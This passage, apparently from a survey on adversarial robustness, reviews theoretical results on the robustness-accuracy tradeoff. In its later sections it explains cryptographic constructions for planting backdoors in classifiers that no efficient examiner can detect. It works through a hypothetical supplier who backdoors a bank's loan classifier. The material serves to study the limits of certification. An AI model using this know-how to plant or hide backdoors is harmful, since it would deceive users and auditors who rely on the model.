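$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

The factor comes from inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Moving the weak features by 2η gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so an attacked input from class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like an unmodified input from class −1 with a wrong one. A classifier that outputs −1 is right about the unmodified input and wrong about the attacked one. Only 5% of unmodified inputs have a wrong strong feature, while 95% of attacked inputs have a correct one. Each point of clean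 accuracy gained by relying on the weak features can therefore lower accuracy under attack by 19 points.

The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. A common objection is that people recognise objects both accurately and robustly, so image recognition cannot be a task of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network that stopped using those features would lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed.

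### Distances between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

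Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. These included SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed, 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
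| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by 54 steps out of 255 in some pixel value, and a difference of 16 would be enough for the usual perturbation budget of 8. Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy.

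These distances are between images in a finite collection, but the theorem requires every image that could occur to be far from the other classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Data from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that distribution. With 50,000 random examples and 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, about fifty times the 0.08 required for a budget of 0.04. Random points in high dimensions are nearly always far apart, so a large separation shows only that some function is accurate and robust on the images already collected, not that such a function would work on new ones.

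Yang and colleagues' training results are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 93% of the attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of the attacked test images. It could fit the training images robustly but generalised poorly to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, helped in most of their experiments. On SVHN it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%. The robust figures come from a ten-step attack and are probably too high, but the gain in clean accuracy does not depend on the attack. Poor generalisation therefore caused part of the apparent conflict.

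### Simple classifiers

A conflict can also arise when a robust classifier exists but is too complex for the kind of model in use. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 10,000 features, their sum averages 200 in favour of the right class, with a standard deviation of 100. A linear classifier that sums the features is right 97.7% of the time, and still about 97% of the time if random noise moves each feature by up to 0.5. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000 and make the classifier wrong on practically every input.

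Rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding restores the accuracy of 97.7%, because a change of 0.5 cannot turn one value into the other. Rounding would not help with normally distributed features, where a shifted value is as plausible as the original. Clean accuracy is 97.7% in both tasks, but in the task with ±1 features only linear classifiers face a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

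Nakkiran also proved how steep the conflict is for classifiers that add up some subset of the features. For some constant γ > 0, all of them satisfy

$$(\text{error under attack}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

A classifier that uses a single feature is right 51% of the time with or without an attack. Adding features lowers the error without an attack towards zero, but the error under attack must then approach 100%.

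In his second example, the robust classifier is far more complex than the accurate one. Each input contains a random string of bits z and one extra number. The label is g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than guessing unless it runs for a time exponential in the length of z. The extra number is ε if the label is 1 and zero if the label is 0, so a classifier that reads it has perfect clean accuracy. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, and the classifier then has to compute g from z.

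Nakkiran doesn't expect such extreme functions in nature and suggests replacing g with one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. His examples prove that limited models can cause the conflict, but not that image classifiers are limited in this way. To argue that they are, he cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks became more robust, up to a point.

### The number of parameters

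Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. If n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters, they proved that a model f which fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

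$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The formula is for inputs of length about 1, and it omits logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the training error falls below the noise level. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. To keep it from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million and √d is about 55.

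The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs. A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.
- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.

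To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 chosen at random. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, because isoperimetry keeps it close to a single average. One of the two regions therefore has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

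About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height at each training example, which takes d + 1 numbers per example.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Images fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so d should be an effective dimension, which nobody knows exactly. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. This gives 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, far more than robust networks had in 2021. But they also cite an estimate that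 ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, the law would then require about 560 million parameters, which some networks already had.

Later work shows how much the result depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption. According to *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026), the resulting bound for arbitrary bounded inputs is of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. Peter studied inputs whose large deviations are more common than isoperimetry permits, and recovered the original bound for models whose parameters do not greatly outnumber the training examples. For much larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p, which guarantees only that a smooth fit needs at least about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million, compared with 154 million under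 the original bound.

Making a model larger does not always make it smoother. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. These models stayed fragile no matter how large they were, by the study's measure of sensitivity.

The law concerns only how closely a model fits its training examples, so it does not prove that robustness conflicts with accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. This agrees with experiments in which early stopping reduced robust overfitting.

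### Too few examples

Even a sufficiently flexible model may not have enough data to learn a robust rule. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two classes of normally distributed inputs with opposite means, θ and −θ.

Suppose that each of 10,000 features has mean +1 or −1, with signs that depend on the class, and a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use one labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier. Its accuracy exceeds 99.9% because the small correlations between the example and the true mean add up over 10,000 features. But most of the size of each weight is noise, and an attacker can exploit the noise as well as the signal by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the attack reduces accuracy to about 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the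 weights, and accuracy under the same attack rises above 99.9%.

In general, this averaging method needs about ε²√d examples to be robust, for budgets ε up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that any learning algorithm, whatever kind of model it uses, needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples. With fewer, the expected robust error is almost one half. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed therefore grows with image resolution. Learning from ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values each, would take about seven times as many examples as learning from CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072.

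The requirement also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that when features are always +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding the features first removes this need. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost pure black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

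*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the point in a more extreme form with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. In its family of tasks, the sign of the last input value always equals the label, so a learner easily finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Every task in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, which computes the label from the other values. Those values are bits, and the label can be any function of them. If the attacker can erase the last value, the learner has no basis for labelling a string of bits it hasn't seen, and with 50 bits there are about 10^15 strings. Yang and colleagues infer from the distances between classes that a robust classifier exists, but the theorem shows that such a classifier may be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data.

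Even correct extra data can make a model less accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues demonstrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) with a linear rule in three dimensions. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, c), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose output is c. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data gets (0, 0, c). If a second example, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct output of 1, the learner gets (0.5, 0.5, c). This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

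Adversarial training adds examples in much the same way, and the extra constraints can push a model towards a rule that fits the area around each training image but does worse elsewhere. Enough data of the right kind removes the problem. In the example, adding a third point such as (0, 1, 0) would force all the weights to their true values.

The data need not have labels. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust classifier on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear models without label noise, this never increases the clean error and the robust error is no larger than the clean error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step attack at 8/255.

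| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Min-max adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, min-max | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy. The last two rows should be compared with the ordinary network trained on the same images, which reached 96.4%. Relative to ordinary training on the same data, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for min-max training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. A shortage of data therefore explains about two-fifths of the loss, and possibly more, since even half a million extra images may be too few.

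The loss of accuracy also depends on the threat model. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Studies have found different trends in how the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training changes as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank on CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same trend. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it once there were more. Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple model with a small perturbation budget, the gap first widens and then closes as data is added. With a budget large enough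 to change the true labels, the gap remains however much data there is.

### Tasks that take too long to learn

A learner may have enough examples and still be unable to find the robust classifier in reasonable time. Suppose it has a list of 2^1000 candidate classifiers, one of which is robust. Each example rules out some bad candidates, so a number of examples proportional to 1,000 is enough to identify a good one. But checking the candidates one by one would take about 2^1000 steps, and there may be no faster way.

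In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task for which they proved this kind of difficulty. Their result covers learners that use only statistical queries, which ask for averages over the data rather than individual examples. Most known learning algorithms are of this type, including the gradient methods that train neural networks. A robust classifier exists for the task, and a modest number of examples provides enough information to find one, but these learners need a number of queries exponential in the dimension. An accurate classifier that isn't robust is much easier to find.

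If a result covers only one type of learner, another type might still succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addresses this gap by constructing a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A robust classifier for the task does exist, and it can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves, so the difficulty is not that the classes are close together.

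These proofs show that a shortage of computation alone can cause adversarial examples, even with ample data and well-separated classes. The researchers designed both tasks to be hard, so the proofs don't show that the same thing happens with photographs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily with more data and computation, which suggests that learning to classify photographs robustly is at least partly feasible.

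### How far the robust boundary moves

For tasks with two classes, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the Bayes classifier with the classifier that would minimise the robust risk if data, model size and computation were unlimited.

The classifier with the lowest clean error and the one with the lowest robust risk can differ even in one dimension. Suppose that 90% of inputs belong to class A, with mean −1, and 10% to class B, with mean +1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The Bayes classifier switches from A to B at 1.10, where inputs of the two classes are equally common. With a perturbation budget of ε, the boundary with the lowest robust risk is at 1.10/(1 − ε), or 1.22 when ε is 0.1. Moving the boundary from 1.10 to 1.22 raises the clean error only from 7.01% to 7.06%.

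Morris and colleagues proved that something similar holds in any number of dimensions and for any norm. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers. This is the furthest that any input one of them assigns to a class can be from the region that the other assigns to the same class. Within any bounded part of the input space,

$$\text{distance} \le \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth}\end{cases}$$

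An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^{1/(d+2)}, which hardly shrinks with ε when the dimension d is in the thousands. The new rates are the best possible and do not depend on d, although the constant C typically grows with d. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously and that, near the boundary, one class becomes steadily more common than the other as distance from the boundary increases.

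The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but not how many inputs it crosses. In high dimensions, a tiny movement can cross nearly all of them. With only the weak features from the first example, a classifier that answers +1 when their average is above 0 is right 97.7% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.04 moves the boundary by only 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, but it puts 97.7% of the inputs from class +1 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 51%. The robust classifier in that task would not move its boundary this way, but a bound on the distance alone does not rule it out. For a fixed distribution, the loss of clean accuracy must vanish as ε approaches zero, but the theorem does not give its size at a budget such as 8/255.

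Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. It requires on the order of ε^{−Cd} examples, with a different constant C, between 3/2 and 3. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, even C = 3/2 gives a number with almost 7,000 digits. A real learner might need fewer examples than the proof requires, but Morris and colleagues' rough argument, that the examples should come within ε of every point in the space, also gives a number exponential in d. The finite-data guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any realistic image dataset.

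### Small changes that matter

All of these results assume that the allowed changes don't alter what an image shows, but some small changes do. A robust classifier has to ignore those too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats this as a conflict between resisting ordinary adversarial examples and resisting invariance-based ones, in which what the image shows changes but the classifier's output doesn't.

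A budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, is enough to draw a faint version of the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a classifier robust at this budget has to ignore that bar. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't prevent this. Their closest pair of MNIST digits with different labels is 0.737 apart, more than the 0.6 needed for a budget of 0.3, because the dataset contains no faint 7 of this kind. Images in a dataset can be far apart even when people would see the class change well before one image had been turned into the other.

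The conflict arises because one budget in one norm applies to every image and every direction of change. A limit small enough to protect the most delicate images is unnecessarily small for the others, and a limit that suits most images is too large for a few. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that 8/255 is already too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

Wang describes a similar conflict in a network's last layer. The usual last layer scores each class by multiplying the image's features by that class's weights. A last layer can instead use the distance between the features and a typical example of each class. Wang calculated that in high dimensions the usual scores are almost always more sensitive to changes in the features than these distances are. A last layer based on distances is therefore harder to attack, but it also responds less to the small differences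 that separate similar classes.

### What scale could remove

More data would remove the conflicts that Schmidt and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues describe, and unlabelled or generated images can supply some of it. The gains from generated images show that a shortage of data matters in practice. But tasks like those in the No Free Robustness theorem require more data than is feasible to obtain.

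Larger or more flexible models would remove the conflict that Nakkiran found for linear classifiers and provide the parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires, but training would also have to find a smooth solution among the many that fit the data. More computation allows larger models and datasets, but it would not help with the cryptographic tasks, where the time required grows exponentially.

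No amount of data, model size or computation would remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, or make a classifier right about an image whose true label the attacker has changed. Only a smaller attack budget or a different threat model would help in these cases. The invalid images on CIFAR-10 suggest that changed labels already affect a few percent of results at a budget of 8/255. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining loss of clean accuracy comes from useful but fragile features like those in the task, and it cannot be determined from the distances between images in a dataset.

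## What undetectable backdoors imply for certifying robustness

A sound certificate holds no matter who trained the network. The bank could therefore run its own certifier on Snoogle's loan classifier and trust any certificate it produced, though it might not produce any. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some training procedures, a supplier can deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. The implications for certification depend on what the tester can see and how near those adversarial examples are.

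### Three algorithms and a key

The definition of a backdoor involves three algorithms, for classifiers with two classes, +1 and −1:

- Train is the honest training procedure that the client asked for. It takes random labelled examples and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the dishonest supplier's replacement for Train. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
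- Activate takes the key and any input x, and returns a nearby input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite answer.

In symbols, Activate guarantees that

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The radius γ serves as the perturbation budget, and each theorem must specify the norm used to measure it. If h̃ classifies x correctly and x′ has the same true label as x, then x′ is an adversarial example.

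A backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those from Train. Let A be an examiner, meaning any algorithm that receives a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

$$\Big|\,P\big[A(\tilde h)=1\big]-P\big[A(h)=1\big]\,\Big|$$

The probabilities include the random choices made in training. An examiner who guesses has an advantage of zero, and one who recognises 1% of backdoored classifiers and never accuses an honest one has an advantage of 0.01. Undetectability requires every examiner that runs in polynomial time to have a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n as the security parameter n grows. Polynomial time and negligible advantage both describe what happens as n grows, so the theorems don't establish how many years of computing it would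 take to examine one particular classifier.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if examiners who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the backdoor must also escape detection by examiners who have the complete model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention a weaker version, for examiners who see only summary figures such as the average loss.

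### Scope and assumptions

They proved three results.

| Honest training procedure | Assumption | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | One-way functions exist | Black-box |
| One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | White-box |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | The planted clique problem is hard | White-box |

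A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption behind the black-box theorem is about as weak as a cryptographic assumption can be.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The second assumption is that no efficient quantum algorithm can, for every lattice, both estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points and find a full set of short steps in independent directions. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of people who all know one another in a large random network of acquaintances. Here the assumption is that typical cases are hard, not just the worst ones.

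In both white-box results, the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. The cosine version is a well-known method called random Fourier features. Its theorem holds for any efficient method of training the output weights, including methods designed for robustness, and the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who also has the training data. The theorem assumes that the classifier's score is not extremely close to zero at any valid input. If some inputs violate this condition, the guarantee covers only the others.

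Goldwasser and colleagues call the cosine result a proof of concept and the ReLU construction preliminary. Neither white-box theorem applies to most networks in use, which have many layers, all of them trained.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected schemes or connect the weaknesses with any of these assumptions. Anthropic's separate papers on lattices are relevant to the second assumption. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the papers contain a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack on unstructured ones. The second assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not refute it.

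### Why accuracy is testable and robustness is not

An undetectable backdoor leaves a classifier's accuracy practically unchanged, because otherwise counting errors on test cases would expose it. Inputs that set off the backdoor are extremely rare among real inputs. The bank can therefore trust its own accuracy figure even if the classifier has a backdoor.

Testing a model on random variants of an input cannot establish that it is robust, because those variants may almost never trigger a backdoor. If each variant triggers it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester who had tried a billion variants every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of triggering it.

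For the black-box backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This holds even if the algorithm can read the backdoored classifier's weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the black-box backdoor from someone who inspects the model's weights, and they say that such a person may be able to recognise it. The black-box theorem therefore applies only to examiners restricted to queries. A certifier that works from the weights could succeed on honest classifiers and fail on backdoored ones without contradicting the theorem.

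### Adversarial examples that only one party can find

Snoogle's customers would see altered applications that work, and might learn to make their own. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing such examples doesn't help someone without the key produce new ones. The definition compares two people without the key. One has only the classifier, while the other can also request altered versions of as many inputs as they like. The second person's chance of producing an adversarial example different from all those received must be at most negligibly higher than the first person's. The definition compares their chances because most classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find.

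The black-box backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone alter new ones. The cosine backdoor is replicable because anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can alter every other input in the same way. Snoogle's first customer could therefore start a competing profile-cleaning service. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

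Suppose an honest training procedure produces classifiers with 95% clean accuracy and no adversarial examples, and a supplier adds a non-replicable backdoor. True robust accuracy falls to zero, because every correctly classified input now has an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack stays at about 95% for every efficient attacker without the key, even if they adapt the attack to the classifier. The upper estimate from attacks is therefore about 95 percentage points too high, while a sound certifier gives the correct value of zero.

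According to Goldwasser and colleagues, related work in 2020 by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody constructed learning tasks and classifiers for which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. Such a classifier is computationally robust, but it isn't robust by the usual definition of robust risk, which takes the maximum over all allowed changes, including those that nobody can find. A sound certifier therefore could not certify it, even though it is safe in practice.

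Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to protect a classifier from attackers, while the black-box backdoor uses them to give one party control over it. If robustness were redefined to count only efficient attackers, Garg's classifiers would qualify as robust but the bank's would not, because Snoogle is also an efficient attacker and has the signing key.

### Certificates and hidden backdoors exclude each other

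Goldwasser and colleagues argue that white-box undetectable backdoors rule out efficient certifiers that are both complete and sound. Such a certifier takes a whole classifier and decides whether it is robust. It would accept a robust classifier h and reject its backdoored counterpart h̃, so it could tell the two apart. No efficient algorithm can do that if the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

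Real certifiers are usually incomplete and work on one input at a time, but a similar argument for them follows directly from the definitions. Suppose that a sound and efficient certifier succeeds on 60% of random inputs when the classifier comes from Train. An examiner can use it as follows:

1. Draw a random input x from the data.
2. Run the certifier on the classifier at x, with radius γ.
3. Guess "honest" if it returns a certificate and "backdoored" if it does not.

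Write C(h, x) = 1 if the certifier returns a certificate. For an honest classifier this happens 60% of the time. If the classifiers are indistinguishable, it must also happen about 60% of the time for a backdoored one, since any noticeable difference would expose the backdoor. But Activate can change the backdoored classifier's answer within γ of every input, so a sound certifier can never return a certificate for it:

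$$P\big[C(h,x)=1\big]=0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P\big[C(\tilde h,x)=1\big]=0$$

The examiner's advantage is 0.6, which contradicts undetectability. A training procedure therefore cannot have both a working efficient certificate at a given radius and a white-box undetectable backdoor within that radius, though it may have neither.

The argument holds for success rates far below 60%. A certifier that succeeded on 1% of inputs would still have an advantage of 0.01, which is not negligible. A small failure probability also makes little difference. If a certifier is wrong once in a thousand attempts, the second probability rises from zero to at most 0.001.

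The exclusion is weaker for a backdoor that works on only some inputs. If the backdoor works on a share s of inputs, a sound certifier can certify the backdoored classifier on at most the remaining 1 − s, so its success rate on honest classifiers can exceed 1 − s by at most a negligible amount. For example, a backdoor that works on 30% of inputs could coexist with a certifier that succeeds on 60%.

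A certifier must be sound for every classifier a supplier might deliver, not just honestly trained ones, so it must also allow for rounding errors.

### How far the roadblock extends

Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. They add that their reasoning applies to any future robust training algorithm.

This is true of certifiers that rely only on queries, because the black-box theorem covers every training procedure. Part of the conclusion is obvious without cryptography, since testing a million inputs cannot establish how the classifier behaves on the rest. The theorem also shows that a supplier can build the dangerous classifier and efficiently exploit it on any input. Randomized smoothing needs only queries too, but it certifies a vote the user takes over the classifier's outputs, not the classifier the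 supplier delivered.

For certifiers that read the weights, the claim applies to a future training algorithm only if that algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and the proofs provide one only for the two kinds of random-feature network. Conversely, if someone invents a training procedure with efficient certificates, those certificates rule out an undetectable backdoor that works on every input through changes within the certified radius.

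The white-box theorems add to earlier hardness results. Katz and colleagues had already shown that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their hard cases were networks built to encode logical formulas. A backdoored random-feature network is also a hard case, but it looks like the normal product of a standard training procedure. A user therefore can't assume that a network will be easy to verify just because it looks natural.

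Certificates can help rule out backdoors in some real networks but not in others. Mao and colleagues obtained no certificates for the ten images they tried on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. A certifier fails on a network like that whether or not it has a backdoor, so the failure is not evidence of whether the supplier planted one. The largest LipNeXt network has certificates for 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Rounding aside, a backdoor confined to that radius could work on at most 18.3% of those images. This conclusion does not depend on a cryptographic assumption or on trusting whoever trained the network, but it does not cover backdoors that use slightly larger changes.

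### The size of the change

Because the radius matters so much, the size of the backdoor's changes matters too. Goldwasser and colleagues say these changes are far smaller than those of naturally occurring adversarial examples, at about d^ε for a small ε compared with about √d, where d is the number of input values. The comparison depends on the norm, which they don't name at that point.

In the theorem for the cosine network, the supplier can choose any whole number c. The change then affects at most d^{1/c} input values and has an ℓ2 length of 2d^{1/(2c)}. The figure of √d comes from concentration of measure. When inputs are random bits, an attacker may have to flip √d of them to reach the boundary. For normally distributed inputs, the corresponding ℓ2 distance is a constant. The table compares these figures for c = 4 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

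| Measure of change | Distance within which 95% of inputs reach the boundary | Backdoor's change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed, random bits | about 55 | at most 7 |
| ℓ2 length, normally distributed inputs | 2 | 5.5 |

The claim holds for the number of values changed but not for the ℓ2 length of normally distributed inputs. A larger c doesn't reverse the ℓ2 comparison, because the backdoor's ℓ2 length is always above 2.

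The comparison also favors the backdoor, because trained networks usually have adversarial examples much closer than concentration of measure requires, often within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

The cosine backdoor makes large changes to a small number of input values. The root-mean-square change to these values is at least 2, calculated by dividing the ℓ2 length of the whole change by the square root of the number of changed values. That is two standard deviations for standard normal inputs, and twice the range from black to white for pixel values between 0 and 1. A developer would first have to stretch the pixel scale to use such a network on images.

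The black-box backdoor can be much less conspicuous. For inputs made of bits, it changes at most n + 1 of them, so the change has an ℓ2 length of at most √(n + 1). If n is 256, that is at most 257 bits and a length of about 16. But if 257 values in an ordinary image each moved by one step of 1/255, the ℓ2 length would be about 0.06. That is less than half the smallest radius in LipNeXt's results, so a certificate at that radius would cover the change.

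### Doing better without the key

A backdoor gives its owner an advantage only if others cannot do the same thing without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper doesn't check this. They define a backdoor's strength by comparing the best an efficient attacker can do without the key with what the key guarantees. For a backdoor based on small changes, the strength is the size of the change such an attacker needs without the key, divided by the size that suffices with the key. A strength above 1 means the key is useful.

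Bogdanov and colleagues report that the cosine backdoor has strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Anyone can therefore find better adversarial examples for these networks than the backdoor provides.

A calculation shows how this can happen. The network classifies an input by the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

where the entries of each g_i are random with standard deviation 1, each b_i is a random offset, and the output weights w have total length 1. Suppose that someone moves x by a distance t in a random direction. In high dimensions, this shifts each g_i·x by a random amount with standard deviation t, and the average output becomes

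$$f(x)\,e^{-2\pi^2t^2}$$

For t = 1, the factor is about 0.000000003. Even with a million hidden units, f(x) cannot exceed 1,000, so the average after the move is at most 0.000003. The output still varies with the direction of the move, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it is almost equally likely to be positive or negative. About half of random moves of length 1 therefore change the classification, while the backdoor needs a change more than twice as long.

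Adding random noise rarely produces adversarial examples for trained image classifiers, but here a few random attempts are enough. If an honest cosine network gives a different answer within a distance of 1 of practically every input, no sound certifier can succeed at a radius of 2, with or without a backdoor. The cosine theorem therefore doesn't rule out any certificates that users could otherwise have had.

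This objection doesn't affect the definitions or the exclusion argument, and it doesn't apply to the ReLU construction. But it removes the best-developed example of the roadblock. A convincing example would need a training procedure whose honest classifiers are robust at some radius, and a white-box undetectable backdoor that works within that radius.

### Statistical undetectability

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove a result of their own, in which the key is very useful and even an examiner with unlimited computing power and all the weights has little chance of detecting the backdoor. It applies to networks of many layers that meet three conditions:

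- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.
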